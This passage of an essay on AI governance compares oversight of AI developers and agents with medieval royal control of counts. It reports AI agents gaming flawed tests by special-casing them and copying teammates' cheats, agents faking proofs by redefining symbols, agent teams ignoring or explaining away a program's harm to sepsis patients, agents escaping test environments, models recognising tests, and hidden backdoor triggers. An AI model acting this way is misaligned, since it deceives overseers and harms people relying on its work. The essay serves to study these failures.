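The dispute fits the model in one way. The government had other suppliers, so at first it could do without this one, and it acted like a king robbing a baron with a small castle. If Littlejohn is right that the government soon had to come back for the models, it had underestimated what Anthropic could withhold. The approval committee also matters, because barring agencies and contractors from a company works only if they comply and rivals are willing to fill the gap. If the other leading developers had insisted on the same two conditions, the government would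 have had to accept them or do without the best models. It doesn't face that choice as long as one of those developers will supply it without the conditions.

But Anthropic and the government went to court instead of fighting, an option the model doesn't include. Each is relying on judges whom the other will probably obey. As long as that continues, a company doesn't need the equivalent of a castle to make the government's promises believable, and the government can enforce the law against one company without the others' permission.

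A few days after the appeals ruling, companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in a November 2026 note on the administration's new name for AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic have agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Anthropic agreed even though the government still calls it a security risk.

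Under the Accord, the companies offer some openness about their safety work and hope for gentler treatment in return. The agreement is evidence that the administration prefers voluntary terms, but only weak evidence that the government couldn't impose them. Congress could make the same terms compulsory, with fines and inspectors, which no assembly could do for a tenth-century French king. Supporters of the approach can argue that voluntary terms are quicker to agree than a law, and easier to change in a field that moves this fast. If the government were unable to command the companies, the Accord would resemble an oath between a king and his barons, which both sides keep while it suits them.

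How the government responds after the deadline may be better evidence. If a company fails to appoint an auditor and loses contracts or faces a new law as a result, the government had power over it all along. If the government does nothing because officials fear losing access to the company's models, the company has something like a castle, even if the police could enter its data centres.

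## Watching delegates from a distance

Under the White House Accord, six companies promised to hire outside auditors, who should make it easier to find out what those companies are doing. Charlemagne also had trouble finding out what his counts were doing. He could punish a count for disobedience only if he heard about it, and much of what he heard about a county came from its count.

News also travelled slowly. Hall (2026), in *Travel Speed over the Longue Durée*, used day-by-day records of where later English and French kings stayed to estimate that a royal household covered about 15 to 20 miles a day. Messengers in fourteenth-century France could cover 40 to 50. If Carolingian messengers were no faster, a complaint from a county 300 miles away took at least six days to reach the king, and his answer took at least another six to get back. If he went himself, the journey took two to three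 weeks.

The political scientist James C. Scott used "legibility" to mean how easily a ruler can see and measure what he rules. Land registers, standard weights and fixed surnames make a population more legible. Desierto and Koyama quote Scott's description of premodern states as "partially blind", and they count castles among the things that hid a lord's wealth from his king. Charlemagne knew he lacked information about his own realm. Around 811, after more than forty years as king, he told his inspectors to list the benefices of bishops, abbots, counts and royal vassals, along with the crown's own estates, so that he could know how much he had in each district.

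### Oaths and written orders

An oath was the easiest way to hold people to their duty. After one conspiracy against Charlemagne, some of the plotters said in their defence that they had never sworn loyalty to him. He then had officials take an oath from men across the kingdom and list those who had sworn. In 802, now emperor, he demanded a new oath from every male over twelve. He explained in his instructions that keeping it meant more than not rebelling. For example, nobody was to run down a benefice to build up his own property. Everybody was to keep himself in God's service, because the emperor could not watch over each person.

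Charlemagne could see from the lists who had sworn, but not how they behaved afterwards. An oath made disloyalty easier to punish, since nobody could plead ignorance, but it did little to reveal it. Charles the Bald exchanged oaths with his leading men at Quierzy in March 858, and that November his army deserted to his brother.

Written orders, which historians call capitularies, mostly carried information outwards from the court. In 825 Louis the Pious told archbishops and counts to collect copies from his chancellor, pass on further copies within their districts, and have the text read aloud in each county. The chancellor was to tell Louis who had collected a copy, but this would not show him who obeyed the orders. The court also kept poor track of the orders themselves. In 827 an abbot named Ansegis gathered what capitularies he could find from scattered sheets of parchment, and two years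 later the court was citing his private collection.

### The king's inspectors

Kings sent *missi dominici*, or envoys of the lord, to find out whether people obeyed. The envoys usually worked in pairs, a bishop or abbot with a count, in a district of several counties. They read out the king's orders, heard complaints against local officials and judged cases themselves. An order of 779 let them press a count who refused to do justice by living at his expense until he did. A later order limited their courts to January, April, July and October and left the other months to the counts. A man with a grievance against his count in February therefore had to wait until April, and longer if the envoys referred the case to the king.

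Some people tried to bribe Charlemagne's inspectors. Theodulf, later bishop of Orléans, toured the south as one of them around 798 and wrote a poem about the gems, silver and Córdoban leather that people offered him. He refused these but accepted fruit, bread and wine to avoid giving offence. In 802, according to the Annals of Lorsch, Charlemagne stopped sending poorer vassals from the palace and chose archbishops, abbots and counts instead, because they were rich enough not to need presents.

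That made bribery less tempting, but it meant that great landowners inspected other great landowners, and sometimes themselves. A list from 825 names a Count Donatus as one of the two inspectors for the province of Sens. He was probably the Donatus who held Neuilly and the county of Melun, in that same province, and who deserted to Lothar nine years later. In 853 Charles the Bald made Robert the Strong an inspector for Maine, Anjou and Touraine, where Robert was building up his own power. Five years later Robert joined the revolt against Charles.

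Charles had reason to use such men. They knew the district, could tell a real grievance from a false one, and had enough soldiers to make a count listen. A stranger from the palace might be more honest but find out less, and people could ignore him once he had left. But Charles learned about Anjou largely from Robert and had few ways to check what Robert told him.

Loyal inspectors may also have missed a great deal. When Louis the Pious succeeded his father, Charlemagne, in 814, he sent out inspectors of his own. His biographer Thegan claims they found a vast number of people whom officials had robbed of land or freedom. Thegan admired Louis and had a motive to exaggerate. But if even part of this is true, either Charlemagne's high-ranking inspectors had missed much of the abuse over twelve years, or Charlemagne had heard about it and failed to stop it.

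### Assemblies and travelling kings

Kings could also question the magnates directly at assemblies, which met once or twice a year. Hincmar of Reims, in an account of palace government that drew on an older work, wrote that the king asked each man for news from his part of the kingdom. Everyone was supposed to have inquired beforehand among friends and enemies, and to report any unrest and its cause.

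The answers could be frank. In 811 Charlemagne's officials listed the reasons men were failing to turn up for the army. Poor men complained that bishops, abbots and counts found excuses to send them on campaign again and again until they gave up their land. Counts complained that some men ignored them, saying they answered for army service to the emperor's inspectors, not to the count. But such news might be many months old, and it came only from people who attended. A magnate with something to hide could stay at home, and the king could learn little from his absence about what he was doing.

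The king could check on his delegates in person. Bernhardt (2009), in *Itinerant Kingship, Royal Monasteries and the Servitium Regis*, describes kings who did all their governing while travelling around their lands, and considers the practice especially well documented for the Carolingians and for Germany. McKitterick (2011), in *A King on the Move*, disagrees about Charlemagne, because historians have plotted his journeys partly from the places where his charters were issued, and she doubts that these reliably show where he was. If she is right, Charlemagne saw less of his empire in person than the maps suggest and depended more on the inspectors.

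The best evidence for what royal travel achieved comes from England after 1199. King John moved about 220 times a year, and a royal household numbered at least 500 people. Summoning the barons to one place would have been much cheaper. *Itinerant Kings* (Hall, 2024) argues that kings avoided this because barons who met at court could also plot there. Watching them through separate visits cost more but made it harder for them to combine. Once the king's army was clearly stronger than any group of barons, he could safely settle in one place. English kings did so in the 1510s and French kings in the 1640s.

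A king could not visit everyone, so Hall asks which barons were most worth the time. In his model, baron *i* puts effort yᵢ into a rebellion, where

yᵢ = αᵢ + φ Σ gᵢⱼyⱼ.

Here αᵢ is the effort he would make alone, gᵢⱼ is 1 if he has a tie to baron *j* and 0 if he doesn't, and φ measures how strongly one man's effort encourages another's. Suppose there are three barons, each of whom would make an effort of 1 alone, and φ is one half. The second baron has ties to the other two, who have no tie to each other. Their efforts are then 3, 4 and 3, for a total of 10. If the king wins over the first baron, the other two make an effort of 2 each, for a total of 4. If he wins over the second, the other two make an effort of only 1 each, because neither has a tie to encourage him, and the total falls to 2. A king who has time to visit only one baron should therefore visit the second.

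Using family trees and the locations of 208 baronies, Hall found that English kings spent nearly 50 percent longer near a baron's main manor when he became one standard deviation more central to the network of barons. Hall used changes elsewhere in the network to separate the effect of a baron's connections from the appeal of his estate. The study doesn't measure how much the kings learned on these visits.

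In *Rulers on the road*, Muller Crepon, Neupert-Wentz and colleagues (2025) study the journeys of German emperors from 919 to 1519. They argue that powerful emperors could trust their relatives and so went to check on unrelated local nobles, while weak emperors had to watch their relatives and left the other nobles unvisited. A regulator with few inspectors could similarly spend all its time on the largest AI developers and leave smaller ones unexamined.

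### What a provider can see

The provider of a hosted AI model has a far better view than any of these kings had. It can record every request and answer as they happen, for millions of users, without bringing them together. To match this, a king would have needed a daily transcript of everything each count said in court.

Providers don't always keep such records. Some business customers, such as hospitals and law firms, buy terms under which the provider stores nothing, because they have confidential information to protect. There is also a serious objection to anyone holding a permanent record of what millions of people ask, because better oversight of AI systems can mean closer surveillance of their users.

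A full record is useful only if somebody notices what matters in it. Unlike Charlemagne, who had too few reports, an AI provider could have far more than it can read. For example, a provider might handle 100 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are seriously dangerous. If an automatic filter caught 90 of those and wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the others, it would add about 100,000 false alarms. Staff who could read 1,000 flagged exchanges a day would find about one of the 90.

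A provider can also fail to notice that its filter isn't working. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous use. In summer 2026, several developers disclosed that agents had acted outside their test environments (Constantin, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, 2026). OpenAI staff failed to notice one case for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026).

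Chin and colleagues write that the sensing part of control can break down when information is distorted, too coarse or too late, or when it stops altogether. Kings had all of these problems. Hosting largely solves coarseness and delay, but distortion remains, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

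Once someone downloads a model, the developer receives no more information about it. Even a remote count occasionally sent word to the king, if only because he wanted a favour, but someone running downloaded weights needs nothing from the developer and so has no reason to write.

There is also no agreed way to measure what people most want to know about hosted models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is still at an early stage. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at those tests. Even a provider that can read every word a model has produced may not know what it would do with more power, because the model's dispositions, unlike its transcripts, are mostly not legible in Scott's sense.

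### METR and the limits of inspection

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about their safety, is probably the nearest thing AI has to a travelling inspector. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment (goals or behaviour that their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the case for the new rating.

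Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

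A "low" rating based on the models' limited capability is much less reassuring than one based on good monitoring. A king might likewise consider a count harmless because the count has only fifty soldiers, without knowing whether he is loyal. That judgment is sound until the count has five hundred, and AI models are gaining capability quickly. If METR is right about the reason for the rating, it could become wrong even if the models' dispositions don't change.

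The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report, so METR was checking the company's reasoning more than its conduct. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. METR had more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a safety inspection should not spread dangerous know-how. But the company under inspection decides how much of the evidence readers see, so they have to take much of the argument on trust.

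In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. The essay quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 staff and accepts free use of the companies' models, and that Anthropic could end its access at any time. Bank supervisors, by contrast, work for the government, and a bank can't dismiss them.

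This closely resembles Charlemagne's choice in 802. Few people understand frontier models well enough to inspect them, and many of those people know one another. An inspector with no such ties might understand too little to ask the right questions. METR disclosed the ties itself, and its October review was not lenient, so Gyges's suspicion of the staff seems overdone. The point about power is stronger, because a *missus* could hold court in a count's territory on the king's authority, whereas METR needs Anthropic's permission to enter. A law that guaranteed access would fix this even if the same people did the inspecting.

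### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Oversight can also fail because everyone leaves it to somebody else. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this in teams of AI agents. In one task, the agents used 400 patient records to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested the program on 100 more patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The agents were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each, and even if the program discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

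In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager divided it among eight coders, who could not message one another. All nine agents in a team used the same Claude model, and the researchers repeated each arrangement about thirty times for each of five models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 5 points or less with the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without promoting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't assume that better models will make safer teams, or that a team that is safe on one task will be safe on another.

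Srinivasan and colleagues then had another AI model read the transcripts. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients who would die. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix the problem and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's responsibility. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. It is partly a side effect of good behaviour, since developers train agents to stay within their assigned jobs.

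The figures below show the increase in the share of sepsis cases each arrangement caught compared with the ordinary team, in percentage points and averaged across models. The last column shows how much of that gain remains after adjusting for whether agents tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
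| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was one coder who was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file in it. The document was a statement of safety requirements that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. It did little to make agents test the program, but seems to have made each more cautious in its own part. Only the lead and the document together worked reliably across models. The gain from the group chat could have been chance. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system didn't reliably help either.

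These results come only from Claude models, and diffusion of responsibility explained the gap much less clearly on the news task. In a third set of tests, on writing consulting proposals, one older model showed a clear gap, but most of the others showed smaller ones. The single agent is also only a benchmark, since a team that missed more sepsis cases spent less money, which was one of its two goals.

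Something similar happened in 811, when men told their count that they answered to the inspectors instead. Because two authorities oversaw the same duty, a man could avoid both, and each official could assume the other would deal with him. Charlemagne also told everyone to look after his own conduct, which resembles telling all eight coders that they are responsible, and it doesn't seem to have worked much better.

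Beyond that, the similarity is mostly in the wording. The agents shared a goal and gained nothing by ignoring a fault, so the researchers could solve much of the problem by telling one agent to deal with the fault. A count who ignored an abuse was often profiting from it. Robert the Strong already had wide authority over Anjou as an inspector, and giving him more would have made him harder to control. The experiments are therefore useful to a company organising its own agents, but they offer little guidance on supervising rival companies, which have their own reasons to ignore faults.

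## What changes when the asset can be copied

All nine agents in each of those teams ran on the same Claude model. A king with one reliable count could not copy him, and he could not grant the same estate to nine men. Land is what economists call a rival good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves less for everyone else. A developer that gives away a model's weights still has them, so the weights are not rival.

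### Ten estates and ten thousand downloads

Suppose a king has ten estates, each of which supports five horsemen, and he grants one estate to each of ten lords. He had fifty horsemen and now has none. The lords may later divide the land among their own followers, until fifty holders have one horseman each, but the land still supports only fifty horsemen.

Suppose a developer publishes a model and ten thousand people download it. If every holder passes a copy to one new person each month, the number of holders doubles monthly and exceeds ten million after ten months.

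| | Ten estates | One published model |
|---|---|---|
| What the centre has left | Nothing | The same model as before |
| Holders at first | 10 | 10,000, plus the developer |
| Holders ten months later | 10, or up to 50 with smaller shares | More than 10 million, each with the whole model |
| Upper limit | The amount of land | None in the weights themselves |

Real growth would be slower, because most people who want the model would soon have it, and each of them needs chips to run it.

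The imaginary king who granted most of his hundred estates had less to offer and more people to fear after each grant. Publishing weights does not cause the same decline, because a developer can publish a model every year, keep running all of them, and use the same staff and machines to train the next.

A developer that publishes its model can no longer charge much for it, because other companies can host it too. Cheap open models also hurt developers that publish nothing, by undercutting their prices. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, compares costs on security tasks that both models tested solved every time. Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12. If such competition cut deeply into the income that pays for training,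 the leading developers could still weaken slowly, though mostly because of models their rivals released rather than models they released themselves.

A government may even gain when a model is published. The Pentagon had to argue with Anthropic over the terms for using Claude, but it can download a published model and run it without asking anyone. However, a king could command a lord because he could field more men than that lord, and a model that everyone has gives nobody that kind of advantage.

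### Why seizing a copy achieves so little

Confiscating land, as Charles the Bald did when he took Neuilly back from the sons of Donatus, weakened the man who lost it and gave the king something to grant to somebody else. A government that seizes a company's copy of a published AI model achieves neither, because it could have downloaded the model itself and the company can download another copy the same day.

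Even if the police somehow found and erased 99 percent of the ten thousand copies, the remaining hundred would grow to more than twelve thousand in seven months at the rate of copying in the example. By contrast, a tenth-century French king who recovered 99 percent of the crown's lost estates would have become the strongest ruler in western Europe.

Weaker measures can still do some good. Casper and colleagues accept that a model becomes much less accessible when its developer stops supplying it. Most casual users won't search for a file that is no longer on the usual websites, but the determined attackers the government is usually worried about will.

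The government can also punish people for what they do with a model. To do this, it has to find out who is responsible, which is harder when one company trains a model, a second alters it and a third distributes the result from another country. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone along such a chain can introduce harmful behaviour, including a trigger that later users don't know about.

### How quickly a released model ages

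Land kept its value. An estate that supported five horsemen in 900 could support at least as many in 1000, and often more as farming improved. A downloaded model stays the same while newer ones surpass it, so its holder falls behind unless he replaces or improves it.

The research group Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best models, using an index that combines scores from many tests into one number for each model. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. On average, that date was four months earlier, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

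The lag depends on what counts as "clearly better." Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When it required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points takes nearly seven months.

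Four months is therefore close to the shortest lag consistent with the data. The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

Estimates for computer attacks are similar. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model in this field in October 2026 was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This estimate uses a separate index, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes as combining about fifteen tests. Most of these measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack.

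AISI tested the earlier GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, and it did about as well as the best models released four months before it. AISI also tested how far models could get in breaking into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The network had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of how the models rank than of what any of them could do to a well-guarded company.

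AISI measured lags of six to ten months in 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests, but it has widened slightly on Epoch AI's general index. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated the same model level with a four-month-old rival in computer attacks and a six-month-old one overall. A lag of four to seven months fits nearly all of these estimates, but they give little basis for predicting whether it will grow or shrink.

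The best open-weight models are often too large for a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long it took for a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 to run a model with comparable performance. It calculated that such a card could hold a model of about 40 billion parameters if the user compressed the weights. It then compared the best open models of that size with the best models of any size. The average lag was between six and seven and a half months on two sets of exam questions and a combined index, and just over twelve months on a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Small models often do better on well-known tests than in ordinary use, so the voting figure may be more realistic.

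Running a capable model also gets cheaper quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell each year to between a fifth and a tenth of the previous year's level. Someone who can't afford to run a capable model today may be able to afford it later.

Because AI models become outdated, developers who publish weights have leverage over users that kings did not have over landholders. A lord with a good estate had no need to come back for another, but someone who wants to keep up with AI needs a new model every few months. In this respect published weights are a little like payment in silver, which the recipient spends and then needs more of. The leverage is weak while several developers publish, because a user who gets nothing new from one can turn to another.

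Holders can also slow a model's ageing by training it further. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months after releasing GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company said it had used the same base model and that every gain came from later training. Anyone else with the weights, enough machines and enough skill could attempt something similar. A developer that tests a model before publishing it therefore can't be sure how capable the model will become.

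### A constant lag and a fixed danger

If open models, which anyone can download, stay several months behind a developer's best model, the developer keeps its lead. But that delay gives the public much less protection from an ability that becomes dangerous at a certain level, because open models will pass that level too.

In 2026, The Decoder reported Lyptus Research's measurements of how long a human expert would need for the hardest computer attacks that an AI model could usually carry out. For the best closed models, this was about three hours and doubling every 5.7 months. Open models were about 5.7 months behind, or one doubling. If both trends continue, open models will reach three hours about 5.7 months after the measurement, when the best closed models will be at about six hours.

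| | Best closed model | Best open model |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 hours | 1½ hours |
| After 5.7 months | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| After 11.4 months | 12 hours | 6 hours |

The closed model can always carry out attacks that would take an expert twice as long as those the open model can manage. But although the open model can't carry out an attack that takes an expert three hours at the start, it can less than six months later, and from then on anyone with a copy can attempt it.

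An attacker may not need the best AI model available. The makers of the web browser Firefox publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker who reads the fix can work out the flaw. In an October 2026 experiment, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, which was less capable than the best closed models, could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

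AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and repair flaws before comparable open models appear. This approach suits software fairly well, because a repair can make an old attack useless, and a model that was dangerous in January may find few flaws left to exploit by July. It works less well where defence is slower. Half a year is not long to prepare hospitals for a new pathogen, for example, and giving the authorities a better model doesn't remove the instructions for making it from anyone who already has them.

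### Copies that fail together

French lords spent much of their time fighting one another. Fulk Nerra of Anjou seriously threatened the count of Blois, but while the two fought, they were less likely to join forces against the king. The owners of AI systems can quarrel in the same way even if they all use the same model. The comparison changes when the AI agents themselves are the vassals, because copies of one model start with the same abilities and faults.

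If ten lords each have a 10 percent chance of rebelling in a given year, for unrelated reasons, then on average one rebels each year and the king can usually call on the other nine. The chance that all ten rebel in the same year is one in ten billion. If ten copies of a model share a fault, and each year there is a 10 percent chance that some event triggers it in all of them, the average is still one failure a year. But all ten copies fail together in about one year in ten and none fail in the other years, so a run of quiet years would make the copies look safer than the lords.

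Copies could also influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a fault in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, or report the problem, or it could cheat, for example by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass.

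Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted each one. The figures below come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agents could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work, because each agent worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
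| An accepted cheat, with a line saying an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Catching the cheat therefore helped but did not stop other agents from copying it. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw the results went on to cheat. Warnings worked better if they came early. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record had no labels, compared with 82 percent if it already marked the cheat as accepted.

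Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. In networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated reached 30 percent within a few rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When the same networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

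That last result suggests the agents had learned a trick for one problem more than a lasting habit, although in another experiment some of the cheating carried over to new problems. Within a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated.

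The experiments made cheating unusually attractive, because it was the only way to pass and a teammate's code showed how to do it. Other OpenAI models and two small open-weight models were also more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, so the experiments don't show that agents copy one another because they are copies of the same model. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A network that mixed models might therefore contain agents that refuse to pass a cheat on, but every agent in these networks ran on gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so there is no reason to assume that one company's models are always safer.

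Similar behaviour has appeared without a planted cheater. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents trying to prove mathematical statements. One found that it could make a statement trivially true by redefining the symbols in it. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

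It is less certain how strongly agents influence one another outside such experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case where agents seem to have picked up bad behaviour from a message board. The foundation warns that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the board may have encouraged only agents that were already trying to cheat.

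Two companies that run the same downloaded model usually share no team record or message board. Their agents might still read the same public code, and they might make the same mistake without any contact if they face the same faulty test. An outside attacker can also find a trick that works on his own copy and then try it on everybody else's.

### How far copies can diverge

Copies can diverge because their holders can train them on different examples, give them different instructions and let them build up different memories. The clearest evidence that training makes them diverge is the thousands of published variants whose makers have removed the original safeguards. These variants differ from the original in the way that matters most for safety, because they answer dangerous requests that it would refuse. Casper and colleagues also mention variants trained specifically for malicious work.

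Instructions alone can make a large difference. In one of Vaid's comparisons of agents with identical weights, 30 of 68 cheated when they worked alone and their instructions said that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 cheated when they worked in teams with an empty record and without that sentence. This is as worrying as it is reassuring, because a company that puts the same careless sentence into ten thousand agents' instructions may change all of them in the same direction.

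The agents at DeepMind behaved differently from one another even though they faced the same temptation under the same rules, which counts against the idea that the members of a large group must all act the same way. tbreak reports that about 24 percent acted as whistleblowers by checking false proofs, warning others, refusing to take part or filing complaints. Like a loyal count with no army to discipline his neighbours, they couldn't stop the cheating because they had no tools for enforcing the rules.

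None of this shows how much of a shared fault survives when holders change a model. Tests for whether one model was derived from another show that something measurable survives, but that doesn't mean related models will fail at the same time. A useful experiment would compare identical copies, altered copies and unrelated models on the same rare failures, and count how often they fail together.

Divergence also makes faults harder to repair. A bad update to a hosted model reaches every user at once, but so does the correction. When people have altered a published model in thousands of ways, a single fault is less likely to disable every version. But whoever finds a fault in one version has to check the others separately, and the people who hold them can ignore the repair.

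## Computing power as a point of central control

Whoever holds a model can alter its weights freely but still has to run it on chips, which they can't make themselves.

A medieval lord's estates produced most of what he needed, including grain, horses and young men who could fight, and a local smith could forge their spears. In 805 Charlemagne forbade merchants to sell weapons and mail to the Slavs and Avars, and in 864 Charles the Bald decreed death for anyone who sold arms or horses to the Vikings. But neither king could use such a ban to discipline his own counts, because they didn't depend on him for arms or horses.

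Compute is easier to withhold than model weights. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) repeats four reasons from earlier research: a large data centre is hard to hide, a seller can refuse a customer, an inspector can count chips, and very few companies make the chips. None of these reasons applies to a file of weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

Cutting off a company's chip supply works slowly, because chips last for years. Suppose a company owns 6 percent of the world's AI compute when its suppliers stop selling to it. A year later it still has every chip, but if the world's total has tripled, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, its share has fallen to 2 percent. A lord who quarrelled with the king and lived off his own land for a year did not fall behind his neighbours in this way.

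### From lithography machines to rented chips

The most advanced chips require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells these machines. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the leading AI chips. Those chips also need very fast memory, most of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

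In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should keep these stages concentrated so that they could still halt AI development if needed. He points out that chip-making is among the most complex industrial processes ever and that new methods have historically taken decades to mature. A new supplier is therefore unlikely to appear quickly.

Chip design is more competitive. Nvidia leads, but Google and Amazon design their own chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which works with Google to make its chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Competition gives buyers more choice, but the rival chips are mostly made in the same factories and need the same memory.

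Finished chips go mainly to a few very large owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a given chip's top speed. The figures are approximate because top speed is an imperfect guide to a chip's usefulness and the data don't cover every owner.

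These owners each hold far more computing power than any single data centre. At the end of 2025, the largest data centres each held about 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2 percent of the total. A government that wanted to control most of the world's compute would have to reach many sites, but it could do so through a handful of companies.

The companies that develop the best-known models do not always own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025.

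| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 percent range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Its parent company |
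| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Its own data centres |

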